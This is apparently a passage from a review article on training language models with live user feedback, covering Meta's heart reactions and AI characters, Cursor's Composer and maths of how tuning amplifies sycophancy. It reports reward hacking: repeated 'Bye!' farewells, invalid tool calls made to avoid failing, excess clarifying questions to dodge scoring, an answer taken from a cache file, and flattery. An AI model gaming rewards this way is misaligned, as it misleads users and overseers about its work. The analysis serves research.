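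The filter can also discard labels from careful users. The stronger model may be more accurate but also flatter more, and most users may like both traits. A careful user who values accuracy but marks flattery down may then choose each model about half the time. Cai and Li's formula gives that user an attentiveness near zero, the same as someone who clicks at random, so the filter discards their labels.

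## Training on reactions in live products

Two teams at Meta and one at the coding company Cursor have published detailed accounts of training models on their users' reactions. Each team improved the measure it was targeting, but its model also developed unwanted behaviors. In most cases, the developers could trace the behavior to a particular feature of the data or the reward.

### Hearts on Meta's assistant

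Han and colleagues looked for a reaction that was frequent enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users of the Meta AI assistant could give a response a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. The team checked how well each reaction predicted retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the assistant, and controlled for how heavily the person had used it on the first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

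The team chose hearts partly for this reason and partly because the messages that received them tended to be encouraging. But the correlation does not show that getting more hearts makes users more likely to stay. People who like the assistant from the start may give more hearts and also come back more often.

Since only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, the team oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 10% of a million training examples. They trained a classifier, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to estimate the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten turns of conversation. Any response without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had found it useful.

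On newer conversations, the classifier scored a hearted response above one without a heart 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a model and compare their behavior.

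This makes the classifier a good predictor for ordinary updates. But none of the ten versions was trained directly for hearts, so the figure does not show how accurate the classifier remains once a model is trained to score highly on it. Han and colleagues also found it poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses and expected it to help only with tone and style.

Training started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It used three reward models: the heart classifier and two trained on annotators' comparisons of helpfulness and safety. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Every run gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

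| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in hearts runs from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. The calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but one person may send many prompts and some people give far more hearts than others, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Even with a wider interval, the aggressive version's increase would still be distinguishable from zero, but the moderate version's may not be.

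Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because only differences between Bradley-Terry rewards matter. If the helpfulness model is accurate, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline to the aggressive version in about 56% of comparisons.

Most visibly, responses became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. Their average length stayed within 2% of the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

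### From a farewell to a habit

The models trained for heart reactions also produced too many goodbyes. One responded to a greeting with a message that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version responded to a series of gibberish messages with one "Bye!" after another. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the developers wanted the reward to measure.

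Users often left a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. The classifier learned from single responses in separate conversations, so it could not directly distinguish hearts given for the farewell itself from hearts given because the user was leaving anyway. It gave farewells high scores. When one of the policy's four responses contained a farewell, that response was more likely to score highest, and training then made farewells more likely.

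The aggressive version did much more than copy the messages users liked. If 0.72% of all messages contain "bye" and these are twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they make up 1.44% of hearted messages. The aggressive version used "bye" almost twice that often. The next section gives the general formula for this growth.

The aggressive version also added far more goodbyes than hearts. Per million messages, it received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and used "bye" in about 21,000 more messages.

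Han and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on single responses can learn to rank two responses to the same prompt. On a public set of annotators' comparisons, its accuracy was only 3% lower than that of a reward model trained on pairs. But the test data kept one response from each pair at random, so the prompt could not help predict the label. In the product it can, because a user who is saying goodbye is more likely to leave a heart whatever the model answers.

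The other rewards offered limited protection because each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness reward therefore did not directly penalise a useless farewell on a prompt from the hearts set. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only for responses that already score well on helpfulness.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their responses, such as whether the user needed anything else. Some users may welcome this, but it could also raise the heart rate, which is the number of hearts divided by the number of prompts, by shortening conversations. If a user leaves one heart per conversation and the conversation ends after four prompts instead of five, the heart rate rises by 25%, although the user is no happier. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes the general problem that a model can improve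 its results in a live test by changing which prompts users send. Without figures on conversation length, we cannot tell how much of the 28% increase comes from shorter conversations.

### Engagement with Meta's AI characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen successive versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. The goal was engagement, which they measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user takes part. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who take part at all.

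The main reward came from annotators, who saw two responses from a character and chose the more engaging one. The team filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not rely on these features. They also trained classifiers to predict five user reactions: a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback.

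Only the predictions of replies and thumbs-up were reliable enough to use, and the team gave them a minor role. They helped select responses for the model to imitate in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then used the annotators' reward model.

The team ran a seven-day A/B test to compare engagement with each new version and the version then in use. They also calculated the new version's win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred its responses to the old version's. They calculated this for both public prompts and internal prompts from testers and contractors.

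| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

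Preference tuning does not account for all of these gains. Version 9 introduced images on request, and version 10 could send them without being asked. Nie and colleagues attribute nearly all of version 9's increase in breadth, and much of version 10's, to images.

The models also changed in ways that engagement does not measure. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on. Weaker math matters less in an entertainment product than it would in a general assistant.

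### What went wrong in version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic of all eight versions, yet users who chatted with it did so less than before, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 0.2% to 5.6%. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. The low win rate on internal traffic supports this, since a general improvement should have shown up there too. They also mention overuse of emojis, but by their figures 16.7% of version 12's responses contained one, compared with 20.2% of version 10's.

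The team's reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted only 57% of annotators' preferences in the next batch, from October, when they judged logged conversations, and 50%, the same as guessing, when they judged responses in their own live conversations. Retraining on each new batch restored much of the accuracy, but a reward model in use always scores a policy that has changed since the training data was collected.

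After version 12, the team adopted a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Their results only weakly support this rule, since versions 11 and 14 exceeded the limit, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and were among the most successful. The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. But one failure is not enough to establish a threshold for either measure.

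Nie and colleagues cite this failure as one reason for keeping user-signal models out of reinforcement learning. They also found four biases in the signals. One is that users often ignore a clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A classifier trained on these reactions scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question, even when the request is unclear.

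Users also tend to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes, so the classifier favours flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI reported in ChatGPT. The pattern also closely resembles the source of "bye" in the heart experiment.

The remaining two biases come from the conversation rather than the response. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation. It can also rely on how pleased the user sounded in earlier turns. Either way, the classifier can look accurate on new data without having learned much about what makes a response good. These biases may explain part of the heart classifier's 85% accuracy, because that test compared responses from different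 conversations.

### Emojis that the reward model could not see

Nie and colleagues tested whether the reward model, and behind it the raters, causes a tuned model to overuse emojis, as developers tend to suspect. They removed all emojis from the text the reward model received, so it could not score a response higher for containing them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

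According to the team, the policy imitates the conversation so far. The training prompts were partial conversations, and when earlier responses contained emojis, the policy continued in the same style. The team therefore began cleaning the prompts as well as checking the reward. After they cleaned both the example answers and the prompts of stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", those phrases became 60% less common in live traffic.

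Imitation explains why the policy uses emojis better than why it came to use more of them, since it could already imitate its prompts before the first training step. The reward model may have favoured a cheerful tone, and a policy that writes more cheerfully will probably use more emojis. Raters' taste would then still be an indirect cause. Repeating the experiment with emojis removed from the prompts as well could separate the two explanations.

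The experiment shows that a feature can spread even when the reward model has no direct preference for it. A developer who sees a habit growing should therefore check the prompts, the example answers and any traits that tend to accompany the habit before blaming the raters. The evidence that feedback caused the habit is much stronger for "bye", because Han and colleagues found the preference in the reactions themselves.

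### Edits and tool calls at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Cursor first trained on live behaviour for Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

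$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and dismissed fewer unwanted ones.

The company then extended the approach to Composer, a coding agent that can read files, run commands and edit code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

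1. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens of interactions with users.
2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards, and training updates the model.
3. The new version takes a set of coding tests, and if it shows no significant regressions, Cursor releases it.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that reactions to an older version would increase the risk of over-optimising. At Meta, training on prompts from conversations with the latest version, instead of earlier versions, raised engagement depth by 10.6%. Such fast updating is unusual for coding agents. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), most developers still extract user feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training.

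In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time training increased the rate at which edits stayed in the code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

The training also produced two faults. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Failed attempts at a task made similar attempts less likely, but invalid calls were not penalized. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, it began to make invalid calls instead of trying. Cursor fixed this by training on invalid calls as negative examples.

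The other fault was that Composer could avoid a bad score by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Such questions are appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward kept them from becoming more and more frequent, and the rate of editing fell sharply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilised.

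Cursor has continued to look for unwanted habits in its later models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The team added new rewards whenever a bad habit appeared, such as when the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. The team also tests whether the model edits code when a user has only asked a question, which is the opposite of the earlier fault.

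For Composer 2.5, Cursor developed a more precise way to correct tool calls. A session may contain hundreds of calls, so a single reward for the whole session gives little information about which one was wrong. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, and then trains the model to respond without the hint as it would have with the hint. This is similar to the hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but it uses a hint instead of a user's reply.

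### What kept the faults small

Han and colleagues limited the damage by training with several weights on hearts and comparing the results. The moderate version said "bye" more often than the baseline but did not repeat itself as the aggressive version did. The comparison worked because "bye" is easy to count once someone has noticed it. A subtler change, such as agreeing with users more readily, could have accompanied the rise in hearts without appearing in any of their measurements.

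In the work on AI characters, the annotators' reward and the minor role of user signals gave some protection but did not prevent the failure of version 12, which the A/B test revealed. Such tests typically gave a new version to 10% of users, which limited how many people a bad version could affect.

At Cursor, the faults came from specific rules about which behaviour counted, so the team could fix them by changing the rules. A five-hour cycle also lets a repair reach users the same day, but it allows more than 30 updates in a week, the length of one of Meta's A/B tests. A drift too small to notice in any single update could become substantial in that time.

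Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a programmer whose task remains unfinished will object, and the developers can treat the objection as a bug report. This is a good argument for faults that users notice and dislike, but it does not apply to the clarifying questions, which the team discovered by tracking the rate of edits. It also fails for flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered do not report it.

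### Is work a safer signal than feeling?

Whether a programmer keeps a code edit is a feedback signal less vulnerable to flattery than a heart reaction. A programmer who finds that an edit has broken something will probably remove it, however pleasant the explanation was. The signal also arrives after the user has had some chance to try the result.

But an edit can also stay because nobody has checked it, and a model can raise the share of edits that stay by attempting only easy ones. Both of Composer's faults let it avoid producing work that the reward would have judged. Automated tests, which involve no users, have similar loopholes. In one training task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

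The details of a reward can greatly affect whether it encourages clarifying questions. Meta's thumbs-up classifiers undervalued these questions because users rarely reacted to them, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many because asking one carried no risk. We can't tell from either result how often users wanted to be asked.

These were separate projects with different models and purposes, so they cannot show how much a work-based signal reduces reward hacking. They suggest that such a signal's faults are easier to detect and repair. A program can check whether a tool call is valid or count a model's edits, but it cannot check in the same way whether warmth was appropriate. Many conversations also leave no finished work to examine, including role-play and companionship, where training on hearts had its largest effect.

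## How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant say "bye" far more often than its users' mild preference for farewells would suggest. Shapira and colleagues explain this kind of increase with a short proof. They wrote it about sycophancy, but it holds for any feature that a response either has or lacks.

### Reweighting the base policy

Under a KL penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each response's base probability by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Let $g$ be 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for a response without it. The change in the share of responses with the feature is

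$$P_{\text{tuned}}(g=1) - P_{\text{base}}(g=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

Over the base policy's responses, the covariance is the average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ minus the product of the averages of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$. It is positive when responses with the feature have larger weights on average than the rest. Since $Z$ is positive, the feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

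Splitting the responses into two groups makes the formula easier to use. Let $p$ be the base policy's share of responses with the feature, $m_1$ their average weight, and $m_0$ the average weight of the others. Then

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(g=1) - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(g=1)}{P_{\text{tuned}}(g=0)} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The second equation expresses the same result in odds: tuning multiplies the odds of the feature by $m_1/m_0$. (The same paper proposes a penalty on agreement that cancels this factor.)

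When pressure is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change is approximately

$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of the two groups. The difference between them is the reward gap. At low pressure, then, a feature spreads if responses that have it score higher on average.

### From 60% to 96%

Suppose that raters choose the response that agrees with the user 60% of the time, that the base policy agrees 30% of the time, and that reward depends on nothing else. A 60% preference corresponds, as before, to a reward gap of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Every agreeing response therefore has a weight $1.5^\beta$ times that of a correction, and

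$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 1.5^{\beta}$$

The old odds of agreement are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At $\beta = 1$ they rise to 0.64, so the tuned policy agrees 39% of the time. At $\beta = 5$ it agrees 76% of the time, and at $\beta = 10$, 96%. The raters' preference is the same in all three cases.

| Base policy agrees | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 5 | Tuned, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.75% | 5.5% |
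| 5% | 7.3% | 29% | 75% |
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

If raters split 50:50, the reward gap is zero and the multiplier is 1, so stronger optimisation doesn't change how often the policy agrees. If the base policy almost never agrees, its rate of agreement barely changes at first. Shapira and colleagues note that when a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and the amplification almost disappears. But the multiplier grows exponentially with $\beta$, so in this example the policy that started at 0.1% would reach 77% at $\beta = 20$.

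The weak-pressure formula works well at $\beta = 1$, where it gives 38.5% for the policy that began at 30%. At $\beta = 10$ it gives 115%, which is impossible.

The "bye" figures fit the same pattern. The word roughly doubled the odds of a heart, so tuning should multiply the odds of the word by about $2^\beta$. The fourfold increase in Han and colleagues' aggressive version corresponds to a $\beta$ of 2. The match is rough because Meta's training combined hearts with two other rewards.

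Amplification is also why preference tuning works. If raters recognise the correct answer only 60% of the time, the same arithmetic produces a model that gives it 96% of the time. The algorithm cannot distinguish a weak preference for truth from a weak preference for flattery, so it amplifies both.

A value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the strength of the KL penalty. A developer who doubles all the rewards before training therefore doubles the optimisation pressure, even if $\beta$ is unchanged.

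### A few very high scores

Real rewards vary within each group, and under strong optimisation the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose that every correction scores 1, that 99% of agreeing responses score 0, and that the other 1% are charming enough to score 3. Corrections then average 1, and agreeing responses average 0.03. Starting from 30% agreement, tuning at $\beta = 1$ reduces agreement to 16%, as the averages would suggest. Tuning at $\beta = 3$ raises it to 64%, and nearly all of the agreeing responses are then in the charming style.

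Shapira and colleagues prove that the reverse can also happen, with a few excellent corrections eventually outweighing agreeing responses that have a higher average reward. In both cases, a developer who measured only the reward gap, or tested only a lightly tuned model, would predict the wrong direction of change for a heavily tuned one.

Best-of-N selection depends on the top scores too. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. If no two responses tie, the change in the feature's share is

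$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

The formula has the same form as the one for training, but the weight now depends on a response's rank instead of its reward. If every agreeing response ranks above every correction, the policy that agrees 30% of the time will agree 76% of the time under best-of-4 selection and 96% under best-of-9. Training gives the same figures at $\beta = 5$ and $\beta = 10$.

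The two methods differ when the bias is tiny. If raters preferred agreement only 51% of the time, training at $\beta = 10$ would raise agreement from 30% to 39%, while best-of-4 would still raise it to 76%. The 76% figure assumes that the reward depends only on agreement. In practice, differences in quality between responses would usually outweigh such a small difference in reward and change the ranking.

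### How labels create the gap

In the example, raters had the same 60% preference in every comparison. Usually the preference varies from pair to pair, and the reward gap depends on how those preferences combine. Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can reveal how raters value agreement against correction. Shapira and colleagues summarise these pairs with a mixed-pair bias statistic:

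$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing response and $y_0$ a correction, both drawn from the base policy. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is enough data, $B(x)$ equals the reward gap.

Because the statistic averages log-odds, the gap $B(x)$ can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons with corrections. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so servile that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are −4.6 for the servile responses and only +0.41 for the rest, so $B(x)$ is about −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any win rate short of 100%.

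This is less reassuring than it may seem. In my example, the average weight of agreeing responses exceeds that of corrections once $\beta$ passes about 0.1. Tuning then removes the servile responses and makes the ordinary ones more common, and at $\beta = 5$ agreement rises from 30% to about 75%.

The reward gap can also have the wrong sign if the reward model fits the raters' preferences badly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses, in which raters usually prefer $b$ to $d$, $d$ to $c$, and $c$ to $b$. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The mixed-pair statistic is +0.32, favouring agreement, but the best-fitting rewards have a gap of −0.07.

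They also give a bound. If all the probabilities for mixed pairs, true and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the reward model's predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, then the reward gap is at least

$$B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and a 60% preference for agreement, the bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. Keeping the error that low is difficult, but the gap may well be positive even when the error is higher.

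*BA-DPO* (2026), which estimates a separate bias for each annotator, shows why labels alone cannot reveal a bias that all raters share. Adding the same amount to every annotator's bias and subtracting it from the reward that the policy assigns to the feature leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The labels can show that one annotator favours agreement more than another, but establishing what an unbiased annotator would choose requires evidence beyond the labels.

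Shared working conditions could produce such a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may change what annotators reward. If stress shifted judgments in a consistent direction, averaging across annotators would not remove the shift, even if each annotator's state were independent of the others'. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet measured the effect.

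### When users judge answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues consider two reasons why raters might favour agreement over truth. A rater may find a response that agrees with the user kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the response is right.

The second reason is the basis of their conjecture about author-coupled labelling. An independent annotator only sometimes shares a user's misconception, while the person who wrote the prompt normally believes what it says. Suppose one person in five believes extra salt helps bread rise. When a baker plans to add extra salt, believers choose the response that praises the plan 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. Independent annotators will then choose praise in 48% of comparisons, but users who propose the plan will choose it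 in 80%. If the base policy praises the plan 30% of the time, tuning at $\beta = 5$ would reduce praise to 22% with the annotators' labels and raise it to 99.8% with the users' own.

These numbers are invented, and the real difference depends on how strongly people defend their own mistakes. Someone asking a sincere question may welcome a correction more than an annotator expects.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the conjecture. It used an AI grader to score how far responses in three public datasets agreed with the user's claims, and whether the agreement was inappropriate given the claim. The first column of figures below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

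| Dataset and raters | Lean towards agreement | Only the preferred response agreed inappropriately | Only the other response did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: users of an open website | +8.6 points | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Chatbot Arena does not have the strongest overall lean towards agreeable responses, even though its visitors judge answers to their own prompts. This suggests that author coupling is not the main influence. On false moral or interpersonal claims, however, Chatbot Arena's lean is much larger than the others, at 23.4 points compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But when the user had made a false claim and seemed open to disagreement, its visitors slightly favoured the less agreeable response,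 while raters in the other two datasets favoured the more agreeable one.

The datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and sources of responses, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of authorship. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not train any models on these human labels. A direct test would be to have authors and strangers judge the same pairs of responses, then train one model on each set of labels.

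Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak. They also find much of it in cases where the user's claim is valid and agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that raters simply like flattery. But even a weak preference may matter after optimisation. When exactly one of two responses agreed inappropriately, Chatbot Arena's users preferred it about 55% of the time and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers about 58%. If reward depended only on whether a response agreed inappropriately, training at $\beta = 10$ would raise inappropriate agreement from 30% to 78% with the Chatbot Arena preference and to 91% with the HH-RLHF preference. Actual rewards depend on many other things. The grading is also uncertain, since three AI graders flagged between 31% and 42% of the same responses as inappropriate agreement.

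### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added user pressure. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure.

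For each prompt, the team generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and to correct any error. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

The corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar across the three reward models, regardless of size.

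The team then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They applied best-of-N selection to a different model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3, and counted how often the selected response agreed with the user. As N increased, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap.

This result supports the theory, but the test was not very demanding. The same reward model measured the gap and selected the winners, so the test mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. The team also found that the Llama model was more sycophantic after tuning by reinforcement learning than before. That comparison is closer to practice, but it does not show that the measured gaps caused the increase.

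The two sets of responses behind the 30 to 40% figure came from different instructions, so they may differ in confidence, warmth or length as well as in agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model's stylistic preferences could account for part of the gap. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct.

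### Models that were already sycophantic

The theory describes what preference tuning adds to a base policy, but the base policy may already be sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image.

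Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After instruction tuning alone, each model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

Their results are compatible with the covariance formula, which allows movement in either direction and little movement near the extremes. SmolLM3 echoed the user's opinion 91.8% of the time both before and after preference tuning. Tülu 3 rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, an increase of 7.2 percentage points that roughly doubles the odds. On the test of abandoning correct answers, Tülu 3's score fell from 50.9% to 45.1%. Since a base rate near 50% leaves plenty of room for amplification, the fall suggests that its preference data did not reward this fault.

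The study is evidence against the common assumption that a sycophantic model must have learned the habit from its raters. Raters may still have contributed indirectly, because much of the instruction-tuning data came from stronger models that had been through preference tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot trace this influence. The models studied were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the results concern training on live user feedback.

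### Averaging over raters who disagree

So far we have assumed that the raters share one preference, held with some uncertainty. A 60% preference can also come from two groups with firm, opposite opinions. The reward model normally has no information about who supplied each label, so it fits one reward to both groups.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes the rater's identity and, for example, which of two sets of instructions the rater was following. They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability across all raters that a response beats the alternatives.

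Counting preferences shows how many people prefer a response but not how much it matters to them. In one example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. When asked whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most prefer other content. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need it.

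Suppose 80% of users would gain one unit of benefit from other content, and 20% would gain ten units from hearing about the grant. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 1.2 units. But 80% of comparisons favour the other content, so the reward gap is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ against the grant. If the base policy mentioned the grant half the time, tuning at $\beta = 1$ would reduce this to 20%, and tuning at $\beta = 5$ would reduce it to 0.1%.

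Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly. Someone who wants response A to win can vote against its closest rival, B, even when B is compared with a worse response. This lowers B's average and improves A's position. An individual user would need to care a great deal about the model's future behaviour to do this, but an organised group might.

### How a minority preference disappears

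*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a tuned model would reproduce the division of opinion among its raters. If 51% prefer one response and 49% the other, the policy that maximises reward with no KL penalty always gives the first response, because its reward is slightly higher, and never the one the 49% prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

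The KL penalty prevents total collapse here but brings in the base policy's own leanings. If the raters prefer response A with probability $q$ and the base policy gives it with probability $p$, then at $\beta = 1$ the tuned policy gives it with probability

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

This equals $q$ only if the base policy was evenly balanced. In the table above, a 60% preference produces 60% agreement when the base rate is 50%, but 39% when it is 30%. The mismatch remains even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. If the base policy almost never or almost always gives a response, the raters' preference hardly affects the outcome.

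To see how often this happens, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models and compared the probabilities that the base policy gave them. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They take this as evidence of collapse in practice, but they compared the probabilities of exact wordings. As they point out, a long response is less probable than a short one simply because it contains more words. A model can also express the same opinion in many ways, so the probability of one text is a poor measure of how often the model expresses the opinion in it.

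Whether a model should match its raters also depends on the question. If 40% of people prefer a vegan recipe, a model that never suggests one serves them badly, but a model should not make a false statement about salt 40% of the time, even if 40% of people prefer that statement.

### What the idealised model leaves out

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training runs stop before that point, sometimes deliberately, so the nominal $\beta$ can greatly overstate the effect. Jin and colleagues trained at the equivalent of $\beta = 100$. At the optimum for that value, even the 51% preference from earlier would raise agreement from 30% to 96%, if reward depended only on agreement and kept its Bradley-Terry scale.

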